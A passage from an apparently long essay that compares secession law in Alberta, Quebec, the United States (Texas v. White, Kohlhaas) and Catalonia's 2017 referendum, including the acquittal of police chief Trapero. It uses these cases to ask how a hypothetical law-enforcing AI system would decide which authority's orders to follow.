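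He also argues that Alberta's independence would interfere with hunting and fishing rights under Treaty 8, which covers parts of Alberta, British Columbia, Saskatchewan and the Northwest Territories. Provincial boundaries now make little difference to someone who crosses them to hunt or fish under the treaty. If Alberta became independent, its boundaries would become international borders dividing the treaty territory.

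Alberta's lawyers had argued for a much narrower test, under which a proposal would fail only if it did not recognise treaty rights at all. Feasby rejected this argument, calling it "not just wrong" but "dishonourable". The justice minister had told the legislature in May that the section protected treaty rights, but his lawyers argued in November that it did not.

Every proposal to amend a constitution conflicts with the constitution as it stands, so Feasby's test, read strictly, would keep citizens from petitioning for any change to the protected sections, even one they wanted the country to negotiate properly. The best reply to this objection is that Alberta's legislature had written that limit into its own Act. In addition, the right to propose constitutional change that the Supreme Court recognized belongs to elected representatives, so a limit on citizens' petitions does not take it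 away.

If other courts accept the reasoning about consent, it will affect much more than one petition. The Supreme Court said that negotiators must take Aboriginal interests into account, which seems to mean a right to take part in the negotiations. A rule that Alberta cannot inherit the treaties without the First Nations' consent comes closer to a veto, at least over any departure that leaves the treaties in force. No higher court has decided between the two. The difference could determine whether an enforcement AI should treat a departure as lawful when Ottawa and Alberta have both accepted it.

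### The second petition

Alberta's government had introduced a bill to change the Act the day before Feasby ruled. The bill came into force on 11 December 2025, six days after the ruling. *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?* (Bankes, 2026) describes the changes in detail. The amended Act no longer required petitions to conform to the constitution, and the chief electoral officer could no longer refer a proposal to the court. Applicants with pending applications could start again without paying a new fee.

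Sylvestre filed a slightly reworded question the same day. The chief electoral officer approved it on 22 December and issued the petition on 2 January 2026. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation and three Blackfoot nations, the Siksika, the Piikani and the Blood Tribe, went to court. In April, Justice Shaina Leonard barred officials from certifying the petition until she had decided the case. The organisers handed in the signatures they had collected at the beginning of May. Elections Alberta reported in *Citizen Initiative Petition Received, Verification on Hold* that it had locked the sheets in cabinets under constant monitoring.

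On 13 May 2026, Leonard set aside the decision to issue the petition, for three reasons.

The first reason was that the chief electoral officer had misread the Act by using the new provision for Sylvestre's application. The fresh start was only for applications still pending when the amendment took effect on 11 December, and the officer had already rejected Sylvestre's on 8 December, following Feasby's ruling. This argument did not involve treaties. Bankes notes that anyone with standing could have made it, and that it was enough to decide the case.

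Leonard also found it unreasonable for the officer to approve nearly the same question without dealing with Feasby's recent findings about the effect of independence on the treaties. The legislature had removed the constitutional test from the Act, but the constitution still applied, so officials had to take those findings into account.

Finally, she held that Alberta had broken its duty to consult. In Canadian law, a government must consult Indigenous peoples when it knows, or should know, of an Aboriginal or treaty right and is considering an action that could harm that right. The parties agreed on this test but not on how it applied. Knowledge was easy to show after Feasby's ruling. Government action was harder to show, because a citizen had started the petition and the officer who approved it is independent of the government. Leonard relied on the Act, which required the government to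 hold a referendum and implement the result once the officer had approved the petition and verified enough signatures. She therefore treated the approval as the start of government action that could harm treaty rights, and the government had consulted nobody.

The duty to consult First Nations applies before a referendum, rather than after voters have chosen to leave, because of the 1998 opinion. The Supreme Court left the negotiations that would follow a referendum to politicians and declined to supervise them, which gave lower courts a reason to intervene earlier. JURIST's *Alberta judge quashes separation petition for violating First Nations right to consult* explains that Leonard saw the officer's decision as the last step that First Nations could challenge in court.

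Lawyers disagree even about what Leonard decided. Miller and Danyluk write that she confirmed that a petition proposing secession is unconstitutional. Bankes thinks she held only that the officer's failure to consider the problem was unreasonable. OKT Law (2026) notes that she declined to rule on whether the amended Act is constitutional. An appeal judge later observed that she had not decided whether either the Act or the question was constitutional, according to CTV News' *Alberta separatists argue for stay of referendum petition court ruling*. The narrower reading is therefore safer. Accounts also differ on who owed the duty to consult. JURIST's report places it on the chief electoral officer, but the passages that Bankes quotes place it on the government. An AI system that learned about the ruling from summaries could easily adopt a broader rule than the judge laid down.

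### The objections

Danielle Smith, Alberta's premier, called the ruling anti-democratic, and her government appealed on 11 June. Her legal objection is about timing. *‘We think there were errors made in law’* (Hunt, 2026) reports a radio interview in which she accepted that Alberta must consult First Nations in some areas but denied that the duty applies to a citizens' petition. She said petitioners are "just asking us to consider a policy question". She added that nobody would bother to collect 177,000 signatures if a lawsuit could then hold up the petition for months or years.

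The practical worry is fair. The legal argument seems weaker, because the Act separates policy proposals from constitutional referendums, and Sylvestre's petition was for a constitutional referendum. On Leonard's reading, enough signatures would oblige the government to hold a vote and act on it, which goes well beyond considering a question. Smith's argument would be stronger if the legislature changed the Act so that the government could reject the petition.

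Leonard's reasoning is also in tension with the Supreme Court's. She relied on the government's duty to implement the result, but a province cannot implement a vote for independence on its own. It can lawfully do no more than propose an amendment and negotiate, and those negotiations would have to take Aboriginal interests into account. Alberta could therefore argue that any harm to treaty rights was still several uncertain steps away. Leonard thought that waiting would leave First Nations with too little influence over the outcome, and Fasken points out that Canadian courts have applied the duty to consult to other high-level decisions with indirect or future effects.

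The petitioners had a good point about the amendment. At a hearing in June, Justice Alice Woolley of the Alberta Court of Appeal said that parts of Leonard's ruling made her uneasy, including its reading of provisions that the petitioners believed let them apply again (Farrell 2026, *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition*). Bankes suggests that Leonard may have recognised that the legislature wanted to help someone in Sylvestre's position, but she found that its wording did not do so. Two capable judges could read the same short provision differently, on a point that involved neither self-determination nor unwritten principles.

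On 29 June, Woolley suspended part of Leonard's ruling until the appeal. She let the chief electoral officer verify the signatures because she was worried about losing evidence, writing that people who had signed "may move or die" (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta separatists gain partial court win on referendum petition*). But he could not send the petition to the government, since a referendum might then take place before the judges had decided whether the petition was lawful. The organisers counted 301,620 signatures and needed 177,732, which is 10 per cent of the votes cast at the last provincial election. Elections Alberta verified the petition in July, and it went no further.

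The decision satisfied neither side. CKOM reported that the petitioners' lawyer told Smith to "give us our question or resign". The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation accepted the decision but hoped voters would end the matter in October.

### The October vote

By then, Smith had added her own question, on whether to stay in Canada or pursue a binding referendum, to a provincial vote planned for 19 October. Alberta's Referendum Act let the government ask this without a petition. Bankes had warned beforehand that such a question would be open to much the same treaty objections.

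Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026) reproduces the wording, which refers to a legal process that the Canadian constitution requires for such a referendum. The Supreme Court found no such process in 1998. The constitution does not mention referendums on secession, and their results have no direct legal effect. The reference to a legal process may have been meant to cover consultation with First Nations. "Binding" could at most describe what Alberta's government would have to do after the vote, since Albertans cannot oblige Ottawa or the other provinces to let the province secede.

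In the final count, 1,556,316 people voted to remain and 520,233 voted for a second referendum, according to Lavallee-Koenig (2026), in *Alberta referendum official results*. This confirmed the preliminary result of about three to one. Turnout was 70.4 per cent, which Farrell (2026), in *Final numbers in*, describes as the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975. Support for remaining was much lower in some rural districts, such as Drayton Valley–Devon, where it was 54.8 per cent. On any plausible test of clarity, Alberta had not voted to leave, so nobody had a duty to negotiate.

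On 24 October, five days after the vote, Smith said the appeal would go ahead because she wanted to settle when the duty to consult begins. Naheed Nenshi, the leader of the opposition, urged her to drop it and warned that Albertans might have to vote again if the province won. His warning is plausible because the verified petition has more than enough signatures, and if the appeal judges restored it, the Act as Leonard read it would require a referendum. But Woolley had pointed out that the petitioners could win on the grounds Leonard decided and still lose on the constitutional questions she left open.

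### Quebec's new government

On 5 October 2026, two weeks before Alberta voted, the Parti Québécois, which held the 1995 referendum, won Quebec's provincial election with a minority of the seats. It had promised a third referendum on independence in its first term. That promise is harder to keep with a minority, because Quebec's Referendum Act requires the National Assembly to adopt the question. The government needs votes or abstentions from at least one other party, so its opponents could block the referendum without going to court.

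If the Assembly adopted a question, the House of Commons would have thirty days under the Clarity Act to decide whether it was clear, probably while the campaign was starting. Quebec's government could rely on Bill 99 to call a majority of one vote a victory. The Cree and other Indigenous peoples could cite the Alberta rulings and demand a say before the vote. Those rulings interpret an Alberta statute and do not bind judges in Quebec. But section 35 also applies in Quebec, and it protects the Cree's 1975 agreement with the federal and Quebec governments over northern lands as a treaty. An AI system could list all these claims accurately in advance, but it would still have no ruling on how large a majority is enough, or on whether Quebec could take the north with it without the Cree's consent.

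## Did Texas v. White settle whether an American state may secede?

American courts treat it as settled that a state cannot leave the United States on its own. They rely mainly on *Texas v. White*, an 1869 U.S. Supreme Court decision about who owned some government bonds. No such ruling existed when eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. Officials disagreed about whether a state could lawfully leave, and even those who thought it could not were unsure whether the federal government could use force to keep it.

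### What an official could have known

In December 1860, a customs officer or army commander had very little law on secession to consult. The Constitution does not mention it, Congress had passed no law about it, and the Supreme Court had never ruled on it, as the Tennessee Valley Civil War Round Table's *Was Secession Legal* (2023) points out. There were two main theories about whether a state could lawfully secede.

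The seceding states relied on the compact theory, which treats the Constitution as an agreement between sovereign states. They argued that because each state had joined by the vote of a convention of its people, it could leave in the same way. Jefferson Davis, who had led the Confederacy, still maintained after its defeat that the states had joined voluntarily "as sovereign communities" and could rightfully withdraw (*The Rise and Fall of the Confederate Government, Volume 1*). Supporters of the theory also cite the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states.

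One version of the theory lets a state leave whenever it likes, and another only if the other states have broken the agreement. The legal scholar Peter Radan has recently defended the second, arguing that the free states broke the Constitution's pro-slavery clauses and so released the slave states from the contract. Emerging Civil War's *Book Review* (2024) calls his case impressive but arguably one-sided, partly because he dismisses Alexander Hamilton's call for a "strict and indissoluble Union" as a mere hope. The second version also needs someone to decide whether the agreement has been broken. If each state decides for itself, the two versions are hard to tell apart in practice.

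Abraham Lincoln set out the perpetual-union theory in his first inaugural address on 4 March 1861, after seven states had declared their secession. Fabe (2010), in *Kohlhaas v. State, Office of the Lieutenant Governor*, an Alaskan judgment, quotes his main claims that the Union was "perpetual", that no state could lawfully leave "upon its own mere motion", and that ordinances of secession were "legally void". Lincoln also argued that even if the Union were a contract, one party could break it but all would have to agree to end it.

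President James Buchanan, Lincoln's predecessor, had already made much of this argument in his *Fourth Annual Message* of 3 December 1860. He blamed the crisis on Northern agitation against slavery, so he was not looking for reasons to side with Lincoln. But he thought the compact theory would make the Union "a rope of sand". He pointed out that the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, had declared the Union perpetual, and that the Constitution's preamble promised "a more perfect union". He also claimed that nobody in the ratification debates had even hinted that an unhappy state could leave, though this would have been the obvious way to reassure people who feared federal power.

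That last claim is too strong. When Virginia ratified the Constitution in 1788, its convention declared that the people of the United States could take back the powers they had granted if the government used them to oppress. But "the people of the United States" could mean the whole nation rather than Virginia alone. A careful official who read all this could have leaned towards Lincoln and Buchanan's view, but could not have considered the question settled.

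### Buchanan's two answers

According to the Civil War Encyclopedia's *United States Government, 1861*, Buchanan had asked his attorney general, Jeremiah Black, about the government's power to collect customs duties, protect its property and put down groups too strong for the ordinary courts. Black replied on 20 November 1860, a month before South Carolina became the first state to secede. House Divided, a Dickinson College history site, reports that Black had at first believed in a right to secede but did not urge the president to endorse it. Black advised that the government could collect duties, defend its property and execute the laws, but only peacefully.

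Black was more guarded about war against a state. In the text reproduced in Thuersam's *Attorney General Black's Opinion of November 20, 1860* (2012), he left the question to Congress but noted that the Constitution does not expressly grant the power to wage such a war. He also warned that it would amount to expelling the state from the Union.

In his message to Congress two weeks later, Buchanan went further, saying that secession was "neither more nor less than revolution" and that no part of the federal government had the power to force a state to stay. He argued that the federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and that making war on a state is not among them. The drafters of 1787 had considered a clause allowing force against a "delinquent State" and dropped it after James Madison objected that using it would look like a declaration of war. Buchanan added that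 even a victorious army could not make people elect senators, so the government would have to rule the conquered state as a province.

Buchanan still thought he had to enforce federal law against individuals. In South Carolina this had become nearly impossible, because the federal judge, district attorney and marshal had all resigned. Acts of 1795 and 1807 let the president send troops to help a marshal carry out a court's orders, but the state now had no federal court to issue orders and no marshal to carry them out. Customs officers in Charleston were still collecting duties, and the commander of the forts had orders to act "strictly on the defensive". Buchanan also said he had no authority to recognise South Carolina's independence.

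Many people found this position feeble. The Philadelphia Press, quoted in Civil War Months' *A Desire to Stand Between the Factions* (2025), accused the cabinet of submitting to "the scandalous idea that a State may peacefully secede". But the two answers are consistent, because even if a state leaves unlawfully, that does not by itself make every forcible response lawful. One newspaper editorial of the period, reprinted in the American Historical Association's *The Question of Force*, shared Buchanan's doubts. It held that the government must protect its property and could not recognise any state as out of the Union. If several states left together, though, it said Congress and the people would have to decide whether to preserve the Union by force, and whether a Union preserved that way was worth having.

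The weak point in Buchanan's argument is the distinction between coercing a state and enforcing the law against its residents. If secession is void, the residents must still obey federal law, and an army sent to enforce it can do almost everything that an army sent against the state could do. In April 1861, after Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter in Charleston harbour, Lincoln called out 75,000 militiamen against "combinations" too powerful for courts and marshals to suppress, which on his theory was not making war on any state. He took the language about combinations from the 1795 Act, which Buchanan had thought inadequate.

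An enforcement AI instructed never to coerce a departing member would face the same difficulty. The federal government in the hypothetical case could describe closing the provincial boundary as a measure against the province, or as a way to stop individuals from moving goods without paying federal duties. The system would need a rule for deciding which description to apply.

### A quarrel over bonds

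*Texas v. White* arose from a dispute over federal bonds. In 1850 Congress offered Texas $10 million in bonds to settle its boundary claims, and the federal government handed over half of that amount as 5,000 bonds of $1,000 each. The bonds were payable to Texas "or bearer", so in principle anyone holding one could collect the money, but a Texas law barred holders from using a bond until the governor had signed it.

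In January 1862, when Texas was in the Confederacy, its legislature repealed the signature rule and told a military board to use the remaining bonds to pay for the state's defence. Three years later the board agreed to trade 135 of them, and 76 more in England, to George White and John Chiles for medicines and cotton cards, the brushes used to comb cotton before spinning. The goods never arrived, and Chiles said disbanded soldiers had destroyed them on the way. After the war, a new Texas government sued to get the bonds back.

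Texas sued directly in the Supreme Court, which can hear a state's lawsuit against citizens of other states without a trial in a lower court. Chiles replied that Texas had thrown off its allegiance and could no longer sue as a state. If he was right, the court had no jurisdiction and had to dismiss the case. The judges therefore had to decide whether Texas was a state of the Union. They could not avoid the question by finding that Texas had left and come back, because Congress did not readmit its representatives until 1870.

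### Chase's answer

Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for the majority, thought it "needless to discuss, at length" whether a state could leave for any reason it considered good enough, and he dealt with the point in about two pages. He argued that the Union had grown out of the colonies' common origins and interests, and that the war of independence had strengthened it. The Articles of Confederation had declared it perpetual, and the Constitution was meant to make it more perfect. "What can be indissoluble," he asked, "if a perpetual Union, made more perfect, is not?" The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Texas v. White* notes that he closely followed Lincoln's inaugural address.

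Chase also rejected the compact theory. He wrote that Texas did more than make an agreement when it joined in 1845. It became part of a single political body, and this was final "except through revolution, or through consent of the States". He called the ordinance of secession "absolutely null" and added that if Texas had left, its citizens would have become foreigners and the war would have been one of conquest.

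Texas's voters had approved secession by 34,794 to 11,235, or about 76 per cent, though about three in ten Texans were enslaved and had no vote. Chase held that the vote had no legal effect. Before polling day, the secessionists had already sent delegates to the meeting that founded the Confederacy and arranged for the federal troops in Texas to leave.

Chase separated the state from its government to explain how Texas could have fought the Union for four years without leaving it. He treated a state as mainly a people living in a territory. The people of Texas remained in the Union, but their rights as members were suspended while an unlawful government controlled them. The United States then had a duty to suppress the rebellion and restore a lawful government. Chase based the duty to suppress the rebellion on the powers to put down insurrection and wage war. Since Texas had taken up arms,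 he did not have to answer Buchanan's question about a state that leaves peacefully.

Chase did not treat everything the Confederate government of Texas had done as void. Acts "necessary to peace and good order", such as those on marriages, inheritance and property sales, were generally valid, but acts that supported the rebellion were not. Chase put the sale of the bonds in the second group, even though the board was buying medicine, so Texas won. This distinction would be useful to an enforcement AI today. Even if a province's declaration of independence is void, the AI would have no good reason to stop recognising marriages that the province's registrars record the following week.

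### Grier's objection

Justice Robert Grier dissented. He wanted to decide whether Texas was a state "as a political fact, not as a legal fiction". Texas had no members in Congress and had taken no part in the presidential election of 1868. The army governed it under an 1867 Act of Congress that called it a "rebel State". Federal courts sat there, but they also sat in the Dakota Territory, which was not a state. Grier concluded that Texas was not then a state in the Union, and that whether it was "rightfully out of it or not" was not before the court. He also accused Texas of inconsistency for claiming that it had never left the Union while disowning the contracts it had made in the meantime.

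Two other justices, Noah Swayne and Samuel Miller, agreed that Texas could not sue, because they thought Congress had decided the point and the court had to follow. The vote was five to three. Oxford University Press' *Texas v. White*, a casebook introduction, says all the justices agreed that by 1869 there was only one right answer about secession. That only partly describes Grier's view. He accepted that Texas had lost its claim to a right to secede, but he described this as a verdict "by battle" and called the ordinance "the sovereign act of a sovereign State".

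The disagreement matters for a system that has to act during a crisis. On Chase's approach, Texas was in the Union throughout the war, whoever controlled it. On Grier's, its status depended on what had happened and on how Congress was treating it, so it could change from year to year. Grier's test is easier for an outsider to apply. But it would let a departing member change its legal status by driving out federal officials, and let the union change that status by refusing to seat the member's representatives.

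### How much the decision is worth

Critics have reason to doubt the court's impartiality. None of the eight judges came from a state that had seceded, and Lincoln had appointed five of them. Chase had been Lincoln's treasury secretary, and in 1862 his department generally stopped paying Texas bonds that lacked a governor's signature, after a Texan loyal to the Union warned that the Confederates would try to sell them. A judge with that history would probably have to step aside today. The votes did not simply follow politics, since two of Lincoln's appointees dissented and the majority included Nathan Clifford, a Buchanan appointee. Even so, it is hard to imagine any court in Washington in 1869 holding that the Union had fought an unlawful war of conquest.

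The reasoning is also thin. The word "perpetual" appears in the Articles of Confederation but not in the Constitution. The Articles required every state legislature to approve any change, yet the drafters of 1787 let the Constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, which left North Carolina and Rhode Island outside the new Union for a time. One could fairly reply to Chase that the states had already dissolved one perpetual union by a method its own rules did not allow.

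A weaker objection is that the case was only about bonds. The court could not hear Texas's claim without deciding that Texas was still a state, so the ruling on secession was necessary to the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court did overrule part of *Texas v. White* in *Morgan v. United States* (1885), a case about bonds stolen from a New York savings bank. It rejected the idea that a state law could restrict the sale of federal bonds payable to bearer, and it narrowed Chase's rule about when such a bond counts as overdue. Neither point concerns secession, so an AI system that discounted the whole case because a legal database labeled it "overruled in part" would be making a bad mistake.

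The best argument for the decision's authority is that courts have kept following it. Carpeneti (2006), in *Kohlhaas v. State*, lists other Supreme Court rulings from 1867 to 1880 that treated secession by Louisiana, Georgia and Mississippi as void or without effect. These cases show that the Supreme Court was consistent, but they came from the same period and don't add much independent reasoning. In the last, from 1880, the judges declined to discuss the question because they considered it settled, citing first "the arbitrament of arms" and then the court's own repeated rulings.

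### A petition in Alaska

*Kohlhaas* is the best modern test of this question. In 2003 Scott Kohlhaas proposed a ballot initiative on independence for Alaska, and the lieutenant governor refused to let him collect signatures. Under Alaskan law, officials may reject an initiative for its content at that stage only if its subject is forbidden or existing authority clearly makes it unconstitutional. The Alaska Supreme Court had previously given a law requiring racial segregation in schools as an example of a clearly unconstitutional proposal. Carpeneti, writing for the court, held that secession was also "clearly unconstitutional."

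Kohlhaas raised most of the objections to *Texas v. White*. He argued that the Constitution was silent on secession, that the Tenth Amendment therefore reserved a right to secede, and that the judges of 1869 had written under the emotions of the war. The court replied that the Tenth Amendment can reserve only powers that states had before they joined the Union, and no state had a right to secede from the Union before joining it. This reply is convincing enough for Alaska, which had been a federal territory, but less so for Texas, which had been an independent republic for nearly ten years. A supporter of the compact theory would say that Texas reserved its sovereignty. The court answered the claim that the war had tainted the decision mostly by pointing to the later rulings.

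A state court has to follow the US Supreme Court on the federal constitution even if it finds the reasoning unpersuasive, so *Kohlhaas* is strong evidence of how American judges will rule but weaker evidence of whether Chase was right. An AI system could predict how an American court would treat a unilateral declaration of independence about as confidently as it can predict any constitutional ruling.

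### "Consent of the States"

An enforcement AI could not apply Chase's exception for revolution in advance, because he seems to concede only that a successful revolution creates a new state of affairs, whatever the old law was. His exception for consent, however, implies a lawful way out. Nobody in *Texas v. White* claimed that the other states had agreed to let Texas go, so Chase did not need to explain what he meant by consent, and a later court could treat that exception as a passing remark.

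Kohlhaas's second initiative asked voters whether Alaska should seek changes in the law that would allow independence, and he argued that the states could lawfully consent to it. In 2010 the Alaska Supreme Court blocked this initiative too, because it would require changing Alaska's own constitution, which voters cannot do by initiative. Fabe did not decide whether Kohlhaas was right about consent.

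Chase did not say how many states must agree. Lincoln's point about contracts suggests that all of them must. A constitutional amendment needs three-quarters of the states, now 38 out of 50, to approve it after two-thirds of each house of Congress or a national convention proposes it. A simple majority in Congress might even be enough, since Congress admitted Texas that way, though Chase's insistence that admission was final counts against this. He also did not say whether state legislatures, special conventions or Congress would give the consent, or whether a state could withdraw its consent before the departure was complete. The legal blog Balkinization (2023) compares secession to a divorce, in which the two sides have to negotiate and divide their assets and debts. But an American state that wants to negotiate cannot point to any duty on the others to do so, whereas Quebec could after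 a clear vote to secede.

An AI system enforcing the law could reasonably treat a state's departure as lawful if it happened under a constitutional amendment and as unlawful if it was unilateral. But *Texas v. White* does not settle whether a state could lawfully leave if Congress passed an ordinary law allowing it and thirty other state legislatures approved.

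## Was Catalonia's 2017 referendum unlawful, and who was entitled to say so?

The American judges ruled on secession after a war had already ended it, but Spain's Constitutional Court suspended Catalonia's referendum law on 7 September 2017, more than three weeks before polling day. The government of Catalonia, a north-eastern region of about 7.5 million people, held the referendum anyway. The vote was clearly unlawful under Spanish law, but the Catalan parliament denied that Spanish law was the final authority. This left some 17,000 Catalan police officers with conflicting duties, because they worked for the Catalan government but also had to obey Spanish judges.

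### The "right to decide"

Under Article 2, Spain's 1978 constitution is based on the "indissoluble unity of the Spanish Nation" and guarantees self-government to the country's regions. Article 1 gives sovereignty to the Spanish people as a whole, and Article 149 reserves the power to authorise referendums to the central state. A region therefore needs a constitutional amendment to leave. Changing provisions this basic requires, in order, a two-thirds vote in each house of the Spanish parliament, a general election, a two-thirds vote in each of the new houses, and approval by voters across Spain.

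In January 2013 the Catalan parliament passed a resolution that proclaimed the Catalan people sovereign and concluded that they had a "right to decide" their future, as Ferreres Comella explains in *The Spanish Constitutional Court Confronts Catalonia's 'Right to Decide'*. Spain's government challenged it. On 25 March 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down the claim to sovereignty but let the right to decide stand, provided it did not mean self-determination, according to Catalan News' *Catalonia is not "a sovereign political and legal subject"* (2014). Catalans could campaign for independence as long as they pursued it by constitutional means.

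The judges cited the Canadian opinion on Quebec and added that if a regional parliament proposed amending the constitution, the Spanish parliament would have to consider the proposal. That duty is much weaker than Canada's duty to negotiate, because a parliament can consider a proposal and reject it the same day. The lower house did something similar two weeks later, when it debated a Catalan request for the power to hold a non-binding vote and rejected it by 299 to 47.

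A week after the ruling, the Catalan government's lawyers reported that it left room for such a non-binding vote (Catalan News (2014)). The wording gave them some support, since the court had accepted a right to decide without explaining how anyone could exercise it. But in February 2015 the court struck down the decree that had called such a vote.

### A law above the constitution

On 6 September 2017, 72 of the Catalan parliament's 135 members passed Law 19/2017 on a self-determination referendum. Eleven abstained, and most of the opposition had walked out. The preamble relied on two United Nations human rights covenants, both binding on Spain, that recognise all peoples' right to self-determination. It is doubtful that this right allows part of a democratic state to secede.

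The Constitutional Court's judgment on the law, *STC 114/2017* (Tribunal Constitucional, 2017), records that Article 3 placed the law above every rule that conflicted with it. The drafters' reason was that the law regulated a fundamental and inalienable right of the Catalan people. The article also promised protection to anyone who helped hold the referendum. Under Article 4, parliament would declare independence within two days of the official result if Yes votes outnumbered No votes, whatever the turnout.

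A parliament cannot give itself supreme authority by declaring its own law supreme. The Catalan parliament's powers came from the Statute of Autonomy, the region's basic law, which the Spanish parliament had enacted. Amending that statute takes two-thirds of the Catalan parliament, or 90 votes, yet 72 members voted to override both the statute and the constitution. Supporters replied that their authority came directly from the people, citing the 2015 regional election, in which parties promising independence won a majority of the seats. But those parties had won only about 48 per cent of the votes, so the election was weak evidence of what the Catalan people wanted, and the referendum was supposed to provide better evidence.

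The suspension on 7 September was automatic. When Spain's government challenges a regional law and asks for its suspension, the constitution requires the court to suspend it for up to five months. So on polling day the judges had not yet ruled on whether this law was valid. An official who wanted to follow only final judgments could have used that as an excuse, but not a good one, because a suspended law has no force and the judges had already rejected most of what this one contained. *Cataluña 2017*, a yearbook chapter on the region, recounts that in July they had also ruled against budget items meant to pay for the vote.

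On 17 October, sixteen days after the vote, all twelve judges agreed to annul the whole referendum law. ensegundos.do's *Tribunal Constitucional de España anuló ley de referéndum en Cataluña* (2017) quotes their finding that none of the "peoples of Spain" has a right of self-determination and that the constitution recognises no right to secede unilaterally. They also found that the Catalan parliament had encroached on the state's power over referendums. In the Tribunal Constitucional's press note, *El TC declara inconstitucional y nula la Ley del Referéndum* (2017), the judges also argued that an authority which expressly denies the law gives up its own claim to obedience. That argument persuades people who already accept the constitution, but the Catalan leaders maintained that they were following a different law.

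### The vote and the declaration

The Catalan government reported that 2,286,217 people voted on 1 October, a turnout of 43 per cent. Of the valid votes, 90.2 per cent were for independence, 7.8 per cent were against, and the rest were blank. About 38 per cent of registered voters voted Yes.

No independent body verified these official figures. The members of the electoral board had resigned in September after the Constitutional Court threatened them with daily fines. On the morning of the vote, the Catalan government announced that people could vote at any polling station, which made double voting harder to prevent. Most opponents of independence did not vote. The result would be hard to call a clear majority even under the Canadian court's rule.

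The Spanish government sent National Police and Civil Guard officers, who forced their way into some polling stations and used batons on people blocking the doors. In Barcelona, a rubber bullet blinded a man in one eye. Catalonia's health department counted 1,066 people who needed treatment between 1 and 4 October, including some with anxiety attacks. Spain's interior ministry reported 431 injured officers, 39 of whom needed immediate medical attention. Each side counted its own injured, and it is hard to tell from either total how severe the injuries were.

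Carles Puigdemont, the president of Catalonia, told its parliament on 10 October that he accepted the mandate for independence, then asked it to suspend the effects so that talks could begin. No talks followed, and on 27 October parliament approved a declaration of independence in a secret ballot by 70 votes to 10, with two blank votes and most of the opposition absent. The Constitutional Court annulled parliament's resolutions on 8 November in an order enforcing its earlier rulings (Tribunal Constitucional, 2017).

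Spain's government had already acted under Article 155 of the constitution, which lets it take "necessary measures" against a region that fails in its legal duties or seriously harms the general interest. The government must first make a formal demand to the region's president and then win an absolute majority in the Senate. The Senate gave its approval on the same day as the Catalan parliament's vote. The prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, then dismissed Puigdemont and his ministers, dissolved the parliament and called an election for 21 December. Pro-independence parties kept a narrow majority of seats. No country had recognised the new republic, and Catalan civil servants mostly followed Madrid's instructions without resisting.

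In mid-September, well before any declaration of independence, Spain's finance ministry took over most of the Catalan government's payments to keep public money away from the referendum. The order to freeze accounts in the hypothetical province is a harsher version of this measure. An AI system asked to carry out the Spanish measure could have justified it by the budget ruling, without deciding whether Catalonia was leaving.

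### What the Catalan police did

The Mossos d'Esquadra are Catalonia's main police force. The Catalan interior minister directs them, but when they investigate crimes or enforce court orders they act under judges and prosecutors. Until September 2017 the two chains of command rarely conflicted.

Joaquim Forn, the interior minister, said publicly that people would be able to vote. Prosecutors meanwhile ordered the Mossos to seize ballot boxes and seal the buildings where people would vote. They also appointed a Civil Guard colonel, Diego Pérez de los Cobos, to coordinate the Mossos with the two national forces. On 27 September Mercedes Armas, a judge of Catalonia's High Court who was investigating the Catalan government, took over from the prosecutors. She ordered all three forces to keep polling stations from opening, close any that did open and seize the voting materials, all without disturbing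 citizens' "normal" life.

The next day the force's chief, Josep Lluís Trapero, and his senior commanders met Puigdemont and Forn. The commanders later testified that they had warned of possible violence, asked the politicians to call off the vote, and said that the Mossos would carry out the judge's order. Puigdemont answered that he had a mandate to hold the vote. Trapero also told Spain's Supreme Court in 2019 that he had objected to Forn's public statements, which he considered irresponsible.

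The Mossos planned to send two officers to each of roughly 2,300 polling stations at about six in the morning. Each pair would close the building if they could, or write a report and ask for reinforcements if a crowd stopped them. Parents and neighbours had occupied many of the schools since Friday, so in most places the two officers faced a crowd that would not move. The Mossos closed some polling stations and seized some ballot boxes, but voting went ahead at most stations. The national forces, which used far more violence, also closed only a small share and largely stopped trying in the early afternoon.

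Prosecutors treated the plan as a sham. They charged Trapero with sedition and asked for ten years in prison, or a twenty-month ban from public office if the judges convicted him only of disobedience, according to Ebre Digital. The National Court, which tries serious crimes against the state, acquitted him on 21 October 2020 along with another commander, Teresa Laplana, and two former officials of the Catalan interior department, Pere Soler and César Puig.

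In the Audiencia Nacional's *Sentencia 20/2020* (2020), the two judges in the majority found no proof that Trapero had agreed with the Catalan government to help the referendum succeed. Disobedience also requires an official to refuse an order openly, but Trapero had accepted Armas's order, drawn up a plan to carry it out and shared it with the other forces. The plan failed, but that did not amount to refusing the order. Armas had also told the police to protect public peace, so the order did not require them to close every polling station whatever the harm to the people inside. The majority thought it reasonable to avoid force against large and mostly peaceful crowds.

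The judges had other evidence of Trapero's loyalty to the courts. He had prepared a plan to arrest Puigdemont and his ministers if a judge ordered it, and around the time of the declaration he told the High Court that he was ready. His defence therefore relied as much on what he did before and after the vote as on what he did that day.

The presiding judge, Concepción Espejel, dissented and would have convicted Trapero of sedition. Pérez de los Cobos had testified that the Mossos never meant to stop the vote. La Marea's *La absolución de Trapero pone en evidencia las mentiras* (2020) argues that the acquittal disproved this account. That goes too far, because the prosecution's failure to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt leaves open whether Trapero could have done more. Two officers were too few for a school with several hundred people inside, and the Mossos could have foreseen this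 because the occupations had begun two days earlier.

Trapero is still the closest human parallel to an enforcement AI in this position. He accepted that a judge could give him a binding order, told his political superiors that he would follow it, and then used the freedom it gave him to limit the use of force. He never had to decide whether Catalans had a right to self-determination. His case separates whose order counts from how hard to enforce it, and O'Keefe and colleagues' law-following AI would need an answer to both questions.

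Two differences weaken the parallel. The Mossos were thousands of people who made their own decisions on the spot, and some were stricter than others. A single AI system directing every pair of officers would have made the same choice, including any mistake, at 2,300 polling stations. Unlike an AI system, Trapero also had reason to fear prosecution, and he was eventually prosecuted.

### Prison, pardons and the end of sedition

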